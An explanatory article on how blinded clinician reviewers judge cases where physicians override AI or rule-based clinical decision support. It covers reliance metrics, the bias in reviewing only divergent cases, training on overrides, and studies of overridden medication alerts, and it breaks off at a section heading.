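# Blinded clinician review of cases where clinicians override AI recommendations

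## Overrides, divergent cases and blinded reviewers

Blinded clinician review is a way of judging medical decisions on which a clinician and a piece of software differed. The software is usually clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of these programs follow hand-written rules, for example to warn that two drugs interact. Others use machine learning to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. When a clinician rejects a suggestion, a hospital or researcher may later want to know whether that was a good idea. A common way to find out is to ask other clinicians to read the record and rate the competing decisions. The review is blinded if these reviewers do not know which decision came from the software.

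### An invented case

A 54-year-old woman opens a virtual clinic's app one evening. She has had a cold for a week, and since the morning she has felt a sharp pain in the right side of her chest whenever she breathes in. An AI system processes her answers to the app's questions together with her medical record and recommends that the physician send her to an emergency department.

The physician reads the recommendation and starts the video call. The patient speaks in full sentences. Her pain gets worse when she presses on her ribs, her legs are not swollen, and her watch shows a normal pulse. He concludes that she strained a muscle coughing, advises a painkiller and rest at home, and arranges to phone her in the morning.

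This is an override because the physician saw a recommendation and decided to act differently. It is also a divergent case, a broader term for any case where the recommendation and the decision differ, whether or not the clinician saw the recommendation. If he had sent her to the emergency department, the case would have been concordant.

Some months later, a research team picks the visit for adjudication, a judgement by clinicians who did not make the original decision. Two emergency physicians each receive the patient's answers, a transcript of the call and her earlier record, with nothing from after the call ended. They also receive the software's plan and the physician's plan, typed in the same format and labelled A and B in random order. The team has removed anything that would show which is which, a practice called source blinding. Without it, a reviewer who distrusts AI or is impressed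 by it might judge the plans by their source rather than their content.

The first reviewer rates both plans as acceptable. The second does too, but prefers the referral because pain on breathing in can come from a clot in the lung, which a video call cannot rule out. Two reviewers who rate hundreds of such cases will agree on some by chance, and Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds that level. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

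Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined visits to a virtual urgent care clinic of Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, where K Health's software interviews patients before the physician does. Two experienced physicians scored each case independently, and a third joined them when their scores differed by more than one grade. The team hid the names of the patient and the treating physician from these reviewers, but not which recommendations came from the software. Hiding names protects against favouring a colleague, but the reviewers could still be biased for or against the software.

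### Three questions about one decision

The reviewers did not see how the invented case ends. On Wednesday morning the patient tells the physician that she is short of breath, and he sends her to hospital. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The hospital gives her anticoagulants, drugs that keep clots from growing, and she recovers completely.

The physician's decision was incorrect, because the patient had a condition that needed hospital tests and the software's plan would have got her there a night earlier. Both reviewers thought the decision was reasonable given the information he had. The patient did well, in good part because of the phone call. If she had died during the night, the outcome would have been different, but the judgments of whether the decision was correct and reasonable would not have changed, since the physician would have made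 the same choice on the same facts.

People easily confuse these questions, but each needs different evidence. To score correctness, a study needs a reference standard, the result it treats as the truth, which here is the CT scan. To judge reasonableness, reviewers should see only what the physician could have seen at the time, which is why the research team cut the file off at the end of the call. To learn how the patient did, someone has to follow her up, and her outcome will depend partly on luck and on what other people did for her afterwards.

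A rating scale can blur the distinction. Zeltzer and colleagues asked their adjudicators to grade each set of decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. "Reasonable" on this scale is the second-best grade, and their example is treating a sore throat that is probably viral, against the guidelines. A reader who sees the word in a results table could easily take it to mean "defensible given what the physician knew", which is a different idea. The example for the lowest grade is a failure to refer a "seemingly urgent" case to the emergency department. There the adjudicator does have to consider how the case looked at the time, because a physician who sends such a patient home earns the grade even if the patient turns out to be fine.

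Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Judged by the CT scan, the advice in the invented case was right, so the physician's rejection of it was not appropriate reliance. He may still have been careful, and a study that reports only how often clinicians relied appropriately cannot distinguish careful rejections of correct advice from careless ones.

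Automation bias is the opposite failure, the tendency to follow automated advice when other evidence should have led to a different decision. If the software had recommended rest at home while the patient was gasping for air on the video, a physician who followed the recommendation would have shown automation bias, and the case would have counted as concordant. A review of only divergent cases will therefore miss this kind of error, and experimenters usually test for it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Zeltzer and colleagues partly guarded against this gap by adjudicating a random 85 of their 262 concordant visits as well as all of the divergent ones.

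### Did the clinician look at the advice?

A physician must read a recommendation to override it, and nobody knows whether the physicians in the Cedars-Sinai clinic did. They had to scroll down the page of the electronic record to reach the software's suggestions. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's two senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in a statement published in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*. The 199 divergent visits, 43.2% of the 461 in the study, therefore include an unknown number of overrides, which could be close to all of them or close to none.

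Reviewers can rate the physician's plan and the software's plan whether or not the physician saw the software's advice, but the same verdict calls for different remedies in the two situations. Suppose reviewers prefer the software's plan in most of a set of true overrides. Then physicians are considering good advice and rejecting it, and the clinic would want to know why. If the physicians never saw the advice, the same verdict shows only that they and the software independently reached different conclusions and that the software's were better. The clinic might then get most of the benefit by moving the advice higher on the page. Concordant cases are ambiguous in the same way, since a physician may agree with a recommendation without having read it.

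Some systems use alerts that block the screen until the clinician dismisses them. A dismissal shows that the alert appeared in front of somebody, but not that anyone read it. Even with these alerts, a high count of overrides doesn't measure quality by itself, because the clinicians may be rejecting bad advice.

Whether a case counts as divergent also depends on how the study defines divergence. Zeltzer and colleagues had a computer sort the visits by fixed rules. A visit was concordant only if it matched on the diagnosis group, the prescribed drugs down to the dose, the type of laboratory test, any non-urgent referral and any urgent referral. Otherwise it was divergent. A different dose of the right antibiotic and a missed emergency therefore each count as one divergent case, and the adjudicators have to judge how serious each difference is.

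The study compared the software's initial recommendation, based on the questionnaire and medical record, with the physician's final decision, made after a conversation with the patient. In the invented case, the patient pressed on her ribs during the call, which the software could not take into account. Some divergent cases are disagreements about the same facts, but in others the physician had more information and might have agreed with the recommendation before the conversation.

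### Why ask reviewers at all?

A CT scan settled whether the hypothetical patient had a clot. If a patient has a clot, someone must decide what to do about it, and no test can determine the right decision.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, work through such a decision in a hypothetical case drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small embolism in a minor artery of the lung. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. The physician would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

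Both plans are defensible. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients, but anticoagulants can cause major bleeding, and this patient is more likely than most to bleed. Some studies suggest that clots as small as this one do not always need treatment. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. No further scan or blood test will show which plan is better.

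The patient's outcome doesn't settle which plan was better either, because only one of the two plans is carried out. If the patient takes the drug and bleeds, nobody learns what would have happened without it. A large trial, where one exists, helps a great deal by showing which plan does better on average for a certain kind of patient. But it leaves open whether this patient, given their kidney function and history, is of that kind.

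Pozzi and colleagues observe that one can assess a system's diagnoses for accuracy, but that accuracy applies less well to treatment recommendations. They also point out that the physician and the software may both be wrong, or each partly right. If a review form only lets reviewers choose who was right, they can't record that both plans were bad or that both were good. The adjudicators at Cedars-Sinai scored the software and the physician separately, which allows for both results.

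So researchers ask other clinicians to adjudicate. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for clinical practice by the philosophers Kempt and Nagel, who would bring in a second physician whenever an AI's diagnosis differs from that of the physician in charge. That second opinion comes before treatment and can change it, whereas adjudication comes too late to help the patient. Both rest on the assumption that another clinician's judgement can substitute for the missing test.

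The problem with that assumption is that once a panel's verdict becomes the reference standard, "correct" means "what the panel endorsed", and the first two of the three questions can no longer be told apart. A physician who was right for reasons missing from the file will then count as wrong. The 75-year-old patient, for example, has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about taking them again, but reviewers can weigh that only if the physician wrote it down.

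### The safeguard that regulators count on

These judgements matter because health authorities have made clinicians' overrides part of the safety case for medical AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk medical devices.

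The power to override AI recommendations protects patients only if clinicians use it at the right times. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this safeguard fragile because clinicians have little time and attention to spare. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Because overriding is more work and riskier for the clinician, some in her position would probably give way even when their own reading is better.

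Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School, has the opposite worry. In a 2025 talk reported by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he argued that people who overrule algorithms tend to do worse than the algorithms, citing examples from financial trading, chess, weather forecasting and industrial quality control. He added that in several medical tasks, including reading chest X-rays, clinicians with AI help did worse than the AI alone. He wants clinicians to supervise less closely and leave more of the work to the software.

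Toro-Tobon and colleagues fear that clinicians will accept bad AI advice, while Rodman fears that they will reject good advice. Both can happen in the same hospital, and how often each does is an empirical question. Rodman's comparison with other fields is of limited help because in chess and weather forecasting the outcome is soon known, and anyone can check whether the human should have overridden the algorithm. No such check exists for the patient with the small clot and the history of bleeding, so the evidence has to come largely from other clinicians' judgments of the case.

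## What it means to judge an override appropriate

Suppose reviewers read 100 cases in which a clinician overrode an AI system, and judge the clinician's plan and the AI's plan separately. They find both plans acceptable in 50 cases, only the clinician's in 20, and only the AI's in 30. A hospital can get three quite different answers from these verdicts about how often its clinicians were right to override, depending on the question it asks.

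### Three percentages from the same verdicts

Reviewers asked whether the override was acceptable would say yes in 70 cases, the 20 where only the override was acceptable plus the 50 where either plan was. Asked which plan they prefer, they would choose the override in 45 cases if they split evenly on the 50 ties. Asked whether the override was the only acceptable choice, they would say yes in 20 cases.

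| Question to the reviewers | Override | AI's plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this plan acceptable? | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Which plan do you prefer? (ties split evenly) | 45% | 55% | −10 points |
| Is this the only acceptable plan? | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

The last column stays the same because ties add equally to both sides and cancel out. From these figures, the hospital could truthfully announce that 70% of its overrides were acceptable, and the software's maker that reviewers preferred its product. A study that rates only the override, as many quality reviews might, therefore leaves out the comparison with the AI's recommendation, which readers need most.

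The "preferred" figure is the least stable of the three. It could range from 20%, if reviewers gave every tie to the software, to 70%, if they gave every tie to the clinician. Even a slight preference for more cautious or more fully written plans could move it far within that range. Letting reviewers mark "no preference" removes most of this problem. A forced choice would also count a poor decision as preferred when both plans are bad, though the example includes no such case.

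An override counts as appropriate if reviewers judge that it fits the patient's needs, given the information they were instructed to use. This is close to asking whether the override was acceptable, so a high rate of appropriate overrides does not mean that the software's advice was bad. In 50 of the 70 acceptable overrides here, the advice was also acceptable.

### Why both plans can be acceptable

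Half of the invented cases are ties. This is plausible for treatment decisions, partly because, according to Pozzi and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system can differ on what counts as evidence, how much weight it deserves, or what matters most for the patient.

Their case of the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding involves all of these. The physician, Dr. Parker, can see that the patient is stable, which the software may be unable to detect. Even with the same facts, the two might weigh the earlier bleeding differently, and there is no objective baseline for how much risk is acceptable. Both plans are also cautious, since the full dose guards against another clot and the monitoring guards against a bleed.

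How a reviewer should treat a disagreement between the clinician and the software depends on its cause. If the clinician knew something that the software did not, the study can add the missing fact to the file. If they disagree about how to weigh the evidence, two careful reviewers may also disagree, and this doesn't show that either of them misread the case. If the disagreement is over values, the decision is largely the patient's, and reviewers who don't know what the patient wanted will probably judge by what they would want themselves.

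Pozzi and colleagues use the case to argue against three common views of what a physician should do when the software disagrees. The first, which they find in the work of the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, is that a physician who cares only about getting the answer right should defer to a better-informed system. The second, common in laws and guidelines, lets the human overrule the software but does not specify when to do so. The third is to call in a second physician. They object that all three views treat the disagreement as a contest that somebody has to win.

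Dr. Parker could also reconsider after reading the recommendation and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues do not regard this as overruling the software, since she would have prescribed nothing without its advice. A review that compares final decisions with recommendations would still count it as an override, and reviewers who approved of the short course would credit her alone for a plan that the software had prompted.

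This is a good account of why there is often no single right answer. The claim that disagreement can also improve care, by making physicians more careful, rests on argument and a hypothetical patient. There is also little evidence on the harm done by unjustified overruling. The paper's real example is a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Researchers have hardly studied similar cases with medical AI, as the paper acknowledges.

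They also advise against any standard protocol for resolving these disagreements. A hospital could follow that advice in individual cases and still need to know whether its overrides do more good than harm overall.

### Two clinics with the same software

The share of appropriate overrides is not enough to answer that, as a simplified example shows in which every case has one right decision. Two clinics each use the same AI system for 1,000 cases, and the system is wrong in 100 cases at each clinic.

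| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 40 | 2 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 60% | 83% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Final errors | 80 | 92 |

Without overrides, each clinic would have made 100 errors. Overrides reduced that to 80 at clinic A and 92 at clinic B. Clinic B still looks much better in a review of its overrides, because its clinicians overrode the software only 12 times, perhaps when the mistake was obvious.

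The general relation appears in Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a mathematical treatment of how following and overriding advice affect accuracy. A final decision is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. It follows that

final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term as a share of all cases. For clinic A this gives 90% + 6% − 4% = 92%, and for clinic B 90% + 1% − 0.2% = 90.8%. People improve on the software only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones, so more than half of the overrides must be correct. The share of correct overrides thus shows whether overriding helps on balance. The size of the benefit depends on the number of overrides as well.

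Fewer than half of overrides can be correct. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67.4% of the time. In one version, participants correctly overrode it in 4.1% of cases and wrongly in 10.0%. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, so they would have done better if they had accepted every AI recommendation.

The halfway mark works only if a "correct" override means that the AI was wrong, so it fails when reviewers judge whether an override was "acceptable". In the 100 cases at the start, reviewers found 70% of the clinicians' plans acceptable, but 80% of the AI's plans would have been acceptable. A hospital can therefore report that most of its overrides were appropriate even though overriding is making its care worse.

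The two-clinic example also assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation yields a right decision and that overriding a right one yields an error. This is true by definition when there are only two options, such as referring a patient or not, and Schoeffer and colleagues limit most of their analysis to such decisions. A physician choosing a drug has many options and can replace one wrong choice with another. If that happened in 15 of clinic A's 60 overrides of wrong advice, clinic A would make 95 errors and do worse than clinic B. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If clinic A replaced 20 of the 40 right recommendations it rejected with different but equally good plans, its original total of 80 errors would drop to 60.

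The formula also gives every error the same weight, so an override that prevents a needless throat swab would offset one that cancels an urgent referral.

### Errors that both sides make

Clinic B's clinicians accepted 90 wrong recommendations, the largest number in its column apart from its final errors. None of these is a divergent case, so a review of divergent cases would miss them all.

Suppose that each clinic reviews all its overrides and treats the remaining cases as correct. Clinic A's reviewers find 60 AI errors and conclude that the software is 94% accurate. Clinic B's find 10 and conclude that it is 99% accurate. Both clinics use the same software, and its real accuracy is 90%. The software looks more accurate when clinicians check it less closely. The reviews also undercount the clinicians' own errors, finding 40 final errors at clinic A and 2 at clinic B, when the true numbers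 are 80 and 92.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests argued over a very similar mistake in the 1990s. New tests that amplify genetic material seemed to detect *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, better than the established method of growing it in cell culture. When the new test was positive and the culture negative, nobody knew whether the new test had given a false positive or the culture had missed an infection. Green, Black and Johnson described the usual solution, known as discrepant analysis, in 1998. Investigators ran a further test on the disputed specimens and reclassified the patient as infected if that test was positive. They then recalculated the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

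In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in the *Lancet*, Hadgu (1996) criticized discrepant analysis for retesting only some of the specimens. A positive retest turns an apparent false alarm into a success for the new test, but infections that both the new test and the culture missed are never retested. Even a coin toss in place of the extra test would improve the new test's scores, since about half of its apparent false alarms would be counted as confirmed infections. The criticism spread to other journals, including the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, and Hadgu (2000) repeated it more bluntly in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

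The critics' view has largely prevailed. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. Investigators still retest disputed specimens, but some now treat the results more cautiously. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, reports 86 disputed results that were checked with a third test. The third test matched the new test in 55 of them and the comparison test in 31. The investigators reclassified none because they considered that the third test had its own limitations and they had used it only on the disputed results.

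Clinicians who adjudicate overrides play the same role as that third test. If they side with the software in 64% of divergent cases, they have found that it did better in those cases than the clinicians it disagreed with, but they have not measured its accuracy in cases where the two agreed.

A study that reviews only divergent cases can fairly compare the accuracy of the software with that of the clinicians who used it, provided that its concordant cases really are the same decision. When the clinician and the software make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the divergent cases. However, the study cannot estimate how often both made the same wrong decision, and catching errors is the main purpose of oversight.

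Reviewing a random sample of concordant cases fixes this. Clinic B has 988 of them. If reviewers read 100 chosen at random, they should find about 9 errors, which scales up to an estimate of about 90 for the clinic. The estimate is rough, because finding 9 errors in 100 cases is compatible with a total of about 40 to 160, and a sample of this size could easily miss a rare, dangerous error. But even a rough figure would show that clinic B's main problem is the advice its clinicians accept. The Cedars-Sinai study of virtual urgent care included such a sample for the same reason.

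Reviewers should preferably not know in which cases the clinician and the AI system agreed. Pozzi and colleagues warn of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation", in which a clinician and an AI system agree on a wrong answer, possibly for different reasons, and the agreement makes the clinician more confident in it. A reviewer who knows they agreed could be reassured in the same way.

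### The decision before the advice

A sample of concordant cases would reveal the errors clinic B accepted but not how they came about. Some clinicians may have had the right plan and dropped it when they saw the recommendation. Others may have been about to make the same mistake without it. The software misled only the first group, but the final record looks the same for both groups.

To separate these histories, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asks people to decide before and after seeing the advice, and defines two ratios.

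**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person was wrong at first, received right advice and ended up right ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and received right advice

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person was right at first, received wrong advice and stayed right ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and received wrong advice

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew when to follow the advice would score 1 on both. Both measures exclude cases where the first decision matches the advice, since a person who sticks to a plan that the software also recommends may or may not be relying on the software.

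Clinic B shows why we need to know each clinician's first decision. Its clinicians overrode 10 wrong recommendations and accepted 90. Suppose the 10 who overrode had the right plan from the start. If another 10 also had the right plan but gave it up, and the remaining 80 were already making the software's mistake, then RSR is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If all 90 had the right plan and gave it up, RSR is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The clinic's records would be identical in both situations, even though clinicians in the first mostly need better medical knowledge and those in the second need to stop deferring to the software.

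Schemmer and colleagues measured both ratios in a study of 199 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. With plain advice, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. People mostly kept their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept most of their wrong answers when it was right. When the software highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed. Spotting fake hotel reviews is very different from clinical work, and the participants were hardly better at it than chance, so little can be inferred about physicians from these percentages, although the method is more transferable.

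Reporting only one of the ratios can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A reader who saw only the RAIR result would call the examples an improvement, when they may have made people more willing to follow both good and bad advice.

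Both ratios also leave out cases where someone starts wrong, receives wrong advice and still ends up right, perhaps because the strange recommendation made them look again. This outcome is close to the benefit that Pozzi and colleagues hope for. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, classifies it as appropriate reliance under one scheme and as "beneficial under-reliance" under another. The review adds that little research has examined whether the measures are valid across fields.

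The bigger practical obstacle for reviews of real overrides is that many workplaces never record a decision made before the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point this out, and add that asking for such a decision may make people cling to their first guess. If software interviews patients and sends its recommendation before the physician meets them, there may be no earlier decision to record. Adjudicators can judge the final plan in such a clinic, but they cannot calculate either ratio from the chart. They would also have to decide what counts as right, which is hard when half of the cases are ties.

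### Overrides as training data

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from overrides as well as judging them. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has compared two plans for a real patient and chosen one. Developers already train language models on similar choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs, and a "reward model" learns to give higher scores to the kind people pick. The paper argues that overrides are more informative than these choices because the person choosing is an expert and someone can later check how the patient did.

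All the authors are affiliated with the company Altitude, and they developed the framework during a live deployment in chronic care. They argue that a platform that records overrides from its first day gains a growing advantage, a conclusion in which a company in this business has an obvious interest. They had not yet published a test of the framework's predictions.

In simplified form, their model gives the probability that a clinician prefers plan *a* to the recommendation *r* as

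P(*a* over *r*) = σ(β × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)]).

R is the value of a plan for this patient, given how the clinic gets paid. σ turns any number into a probability. The weight β grows with the clinician's estimated skill in the relevant field, so an expert's override changes the reward model more than a novice's.

The weak point is the assumption that an override reveals a preference about treatment. The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends that a primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Taken at face value, this means that referral is the better plan. But the clinician may have made the referral without concluding that the drug is wrong for the patient. They may refer all such patients out of habit,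 have no time that day to explain a new drug, or work in a clinic with no pharmacist to help adjust the dose.

Singh and colleagues are well aware of this, and sort overrides into five types:

- *Context*: the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not.
- *Judgement*: the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- *Workflow*: the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools.
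- *Protocol*: a local rule requires something else.
- *Capability*: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the plan.

Judgement overrides count fully when the software learns what good treatment is, and workflow overrides don't count at all. Capability overrides mainly train a separate model of what each clinician can do. The paper warns that failing to sort overrides in some such way leads to "suppression bias". For example, if 35 of 50 clinicians reject the heart failure drug because they have never started a patient on it, the software will learn to stop recommending a drug that would have helped.

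The sorting is sensible, but clinicians do not label their overrides, so the software has to infer the type. It treats repeated rejection of the same kind of advice as one sign of a capability override, but habit, a permanently overloaded clinic, or the lack of a pharmacist would produce the same pattern. The software also estimates skill partly by how well its current reward model predicts the clinician's choices. A clinician who often disagrees with the model for good reasons will therefore look less skilled, and the model will learn less from that clinician's corrections.

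The paper acknowledges the circularity and proposes checking the trained model against patient outcomes. Outcomes are also difficult to interpret, because clinicians may refer their sickest patients, who do worse whatever anyone prescribes. The paper names statistical methods for this problem but does not develop them.

Adjudication could supply some of the information missing from the override. Reviewers could rate the clinician's referral and the AI's recommendation twice, once for the clinic as it is and once for a clinic with enough staff. If they favour the referral only for the clinic as it is, the override was appropriate and the recommendation was still good medicine. In that case, the hospital should hire a pharmacist rather than retrain the software. Reviewers at a well-staffed university hospital who knew nothing about local conditions would probably mark the same override as a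 mistake.

Training on overrides can also bring back the selection problem in a worse form. Once the software stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so developers get no new data that could show them dropping it was a mistake. The override rate falls, and the system appears to be improving. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers occasionally show recommendations that the model now ranks low, and check the ones it has dropped against clinical guidelines.

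## Reviews of overridden medication alerts

Researchers first learned to review overrides on much simpler software than today's AI. When a physician enters a drug order into a hospital computer, a program checks it against a list of rules and shows a warning if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, the dose looks too high, or the drug interacts with another that the patient takes. Reviews of these warnings show what happens when clinicians grade thousands of each other's overrides, but they don't measure how good current AI recommendations are, because people wrote the rules by hand.

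Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both ranges are too wide for an average to be very informative.

### From the computer log to a verdict

Reviewers first have to identify the overrides, which is harder than it sounds. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. They wrote a rule for identifying overrides of each type of alert. For example, they counted an interaction alert as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs. To test the rules, a doctor and a nurse from the department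 independently checked a sample of 20 alerts of each type (kappa 0.82), then resolved their disagreements together. The rules matched their final answers 95% of the time. According to these rules, physicians overrode 63.8% of the alerts.

The doctor and nurse judged only whether an override had happened, not whether it was a good idea. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied whether overrides were appropriate in the same department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, and found that the log misses many overrides. Physicians often dropped an order when the alert appeared and entered it again later, which Park and colleagues counted as an override if the order was re-entered within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that the log listed as accepted, at least 155 were overrides.

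The next step is to write criteria for each type of alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this for drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area. They counted an override as inappropriate if the two drugs together raised the risk of certain harms, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. They counted it as appropriate if the drug was an eye drop or a skin cream, since little of it reaches the rest of the body. Other teams have counted overrides as appropriate when the patient had taken the same drug before without trouble, or was dying and received it for comfort.

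Two clinicians, often pharmacists, then read each patient's record and apply the criteria independently. The researchers calculate kappa to measure the reviewers' agreement. The reviewers discuss the cases they disagree on, and a third clinician may decide any they can't resolve.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, agreement between reviewers was very high, with kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.97. This mostly shows that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, and they can agree perfectly even when a criterion is bad. The 23 studies are also not fully independent, because David Bates, a patient safety researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, co-wrote 16 of them. In Seoul, Park and colleagues had three reviewers and criteria for every alert, but kappa was only 0.28 for whether the physician had responded appropriately.

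### Which alerts clinicians are right to reject

Three studies from Boston show how much reviewers' judgments of overrides depend on the type of alert. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. Nanji's team had earlier studied 157,483 outpatient alerts and reviewed 600 of the overrides. Wong and colleagues had two pharmacists judge 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The review by Poly and colleagues also includes this study.

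| Overrides judged appropriate | Outpatients (Nanji) | Inpatients (Nanji) | Intensive care (Wong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Dose | – | – | 43.9% |
| All reviewed overrides | 53% | about 60% | 81.6% |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

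Clinicians often have good reason to override allergy alerts because allergy records are crude. Many patients in intensive care had a recorded allergy to a pill that combines acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The software warned against giving acetaminophen by itself, although the patient may have reacted only to the other drug. Some drug interaction alerts were similarly flawed. When a physician switched a patient from one anticoagulant to another, the software treated the first as still active and warned against giving both.

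An earlier study in intensive care at Brigham and Women's found only 27% of kidney alert overrides appropriate, compared with 87.5% in the later study. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own record system, which staff had tuned for years, with a commercial product, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts now concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no alerts, and the researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant. More overrides were probably appropriate because the alerts had got worse, not because physicians had become better at judging risks to the kidneys.

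The share of overrides judged appropriate varies between studies even without a change of software. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, judged 29.4% of 289 overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate. Nanji's outpatient study, whose team had mostly the same members, put the figure at 12% for the same years. For drug interactions, Poly and colleagues report a range that starts at 0%, but the 0% comes from just 15 overrides in which clinicians had dismissed the warning as inaccurate.

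The pattern may not hold in other countries either. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that clinicians in Saudi Arabia overrode 95% of alerts. Reviewers objected most often to overrides of allergy alerts, which Nanji's reviewers had nearly always judged appropriate to override. A hospital that wants to switch off its least useful alerts should review its own overrides first.

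### Promises to monitor

Clinicians who override an alert often have to pick a reason from a menu, and a common choice is "will monitor as recommended". Reviewers who accept this reason are trusting that the clinician will do the monitoring.

Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in total, and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. They then searched the records to see whether clinicians who had promised to monitor a patient did so. For patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic at slightly too high a dose, monitoring counted if the clinician ordered a blood level within two weeks. Clinicians did the promised monitoring after only 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides in which they had promised it.

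Across all reasons, clinicians carried out the expected action in 214 of the 338 cases. So 43% of the 496 overrides were both acceptable on paper and followed by the expected action, well below the 68.2% that were acceptable on paper. The 43% figure describes clinicians who override unusually often, not the average physician.

The kappa of 0.84 for this study measures agreement, in 80 of the records, on the later question of whether clinicians had done what they promised. Poly and colleagues incorrectly list it as agreement on whether overrides were appropriate.

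### Reading an override rate of 96%

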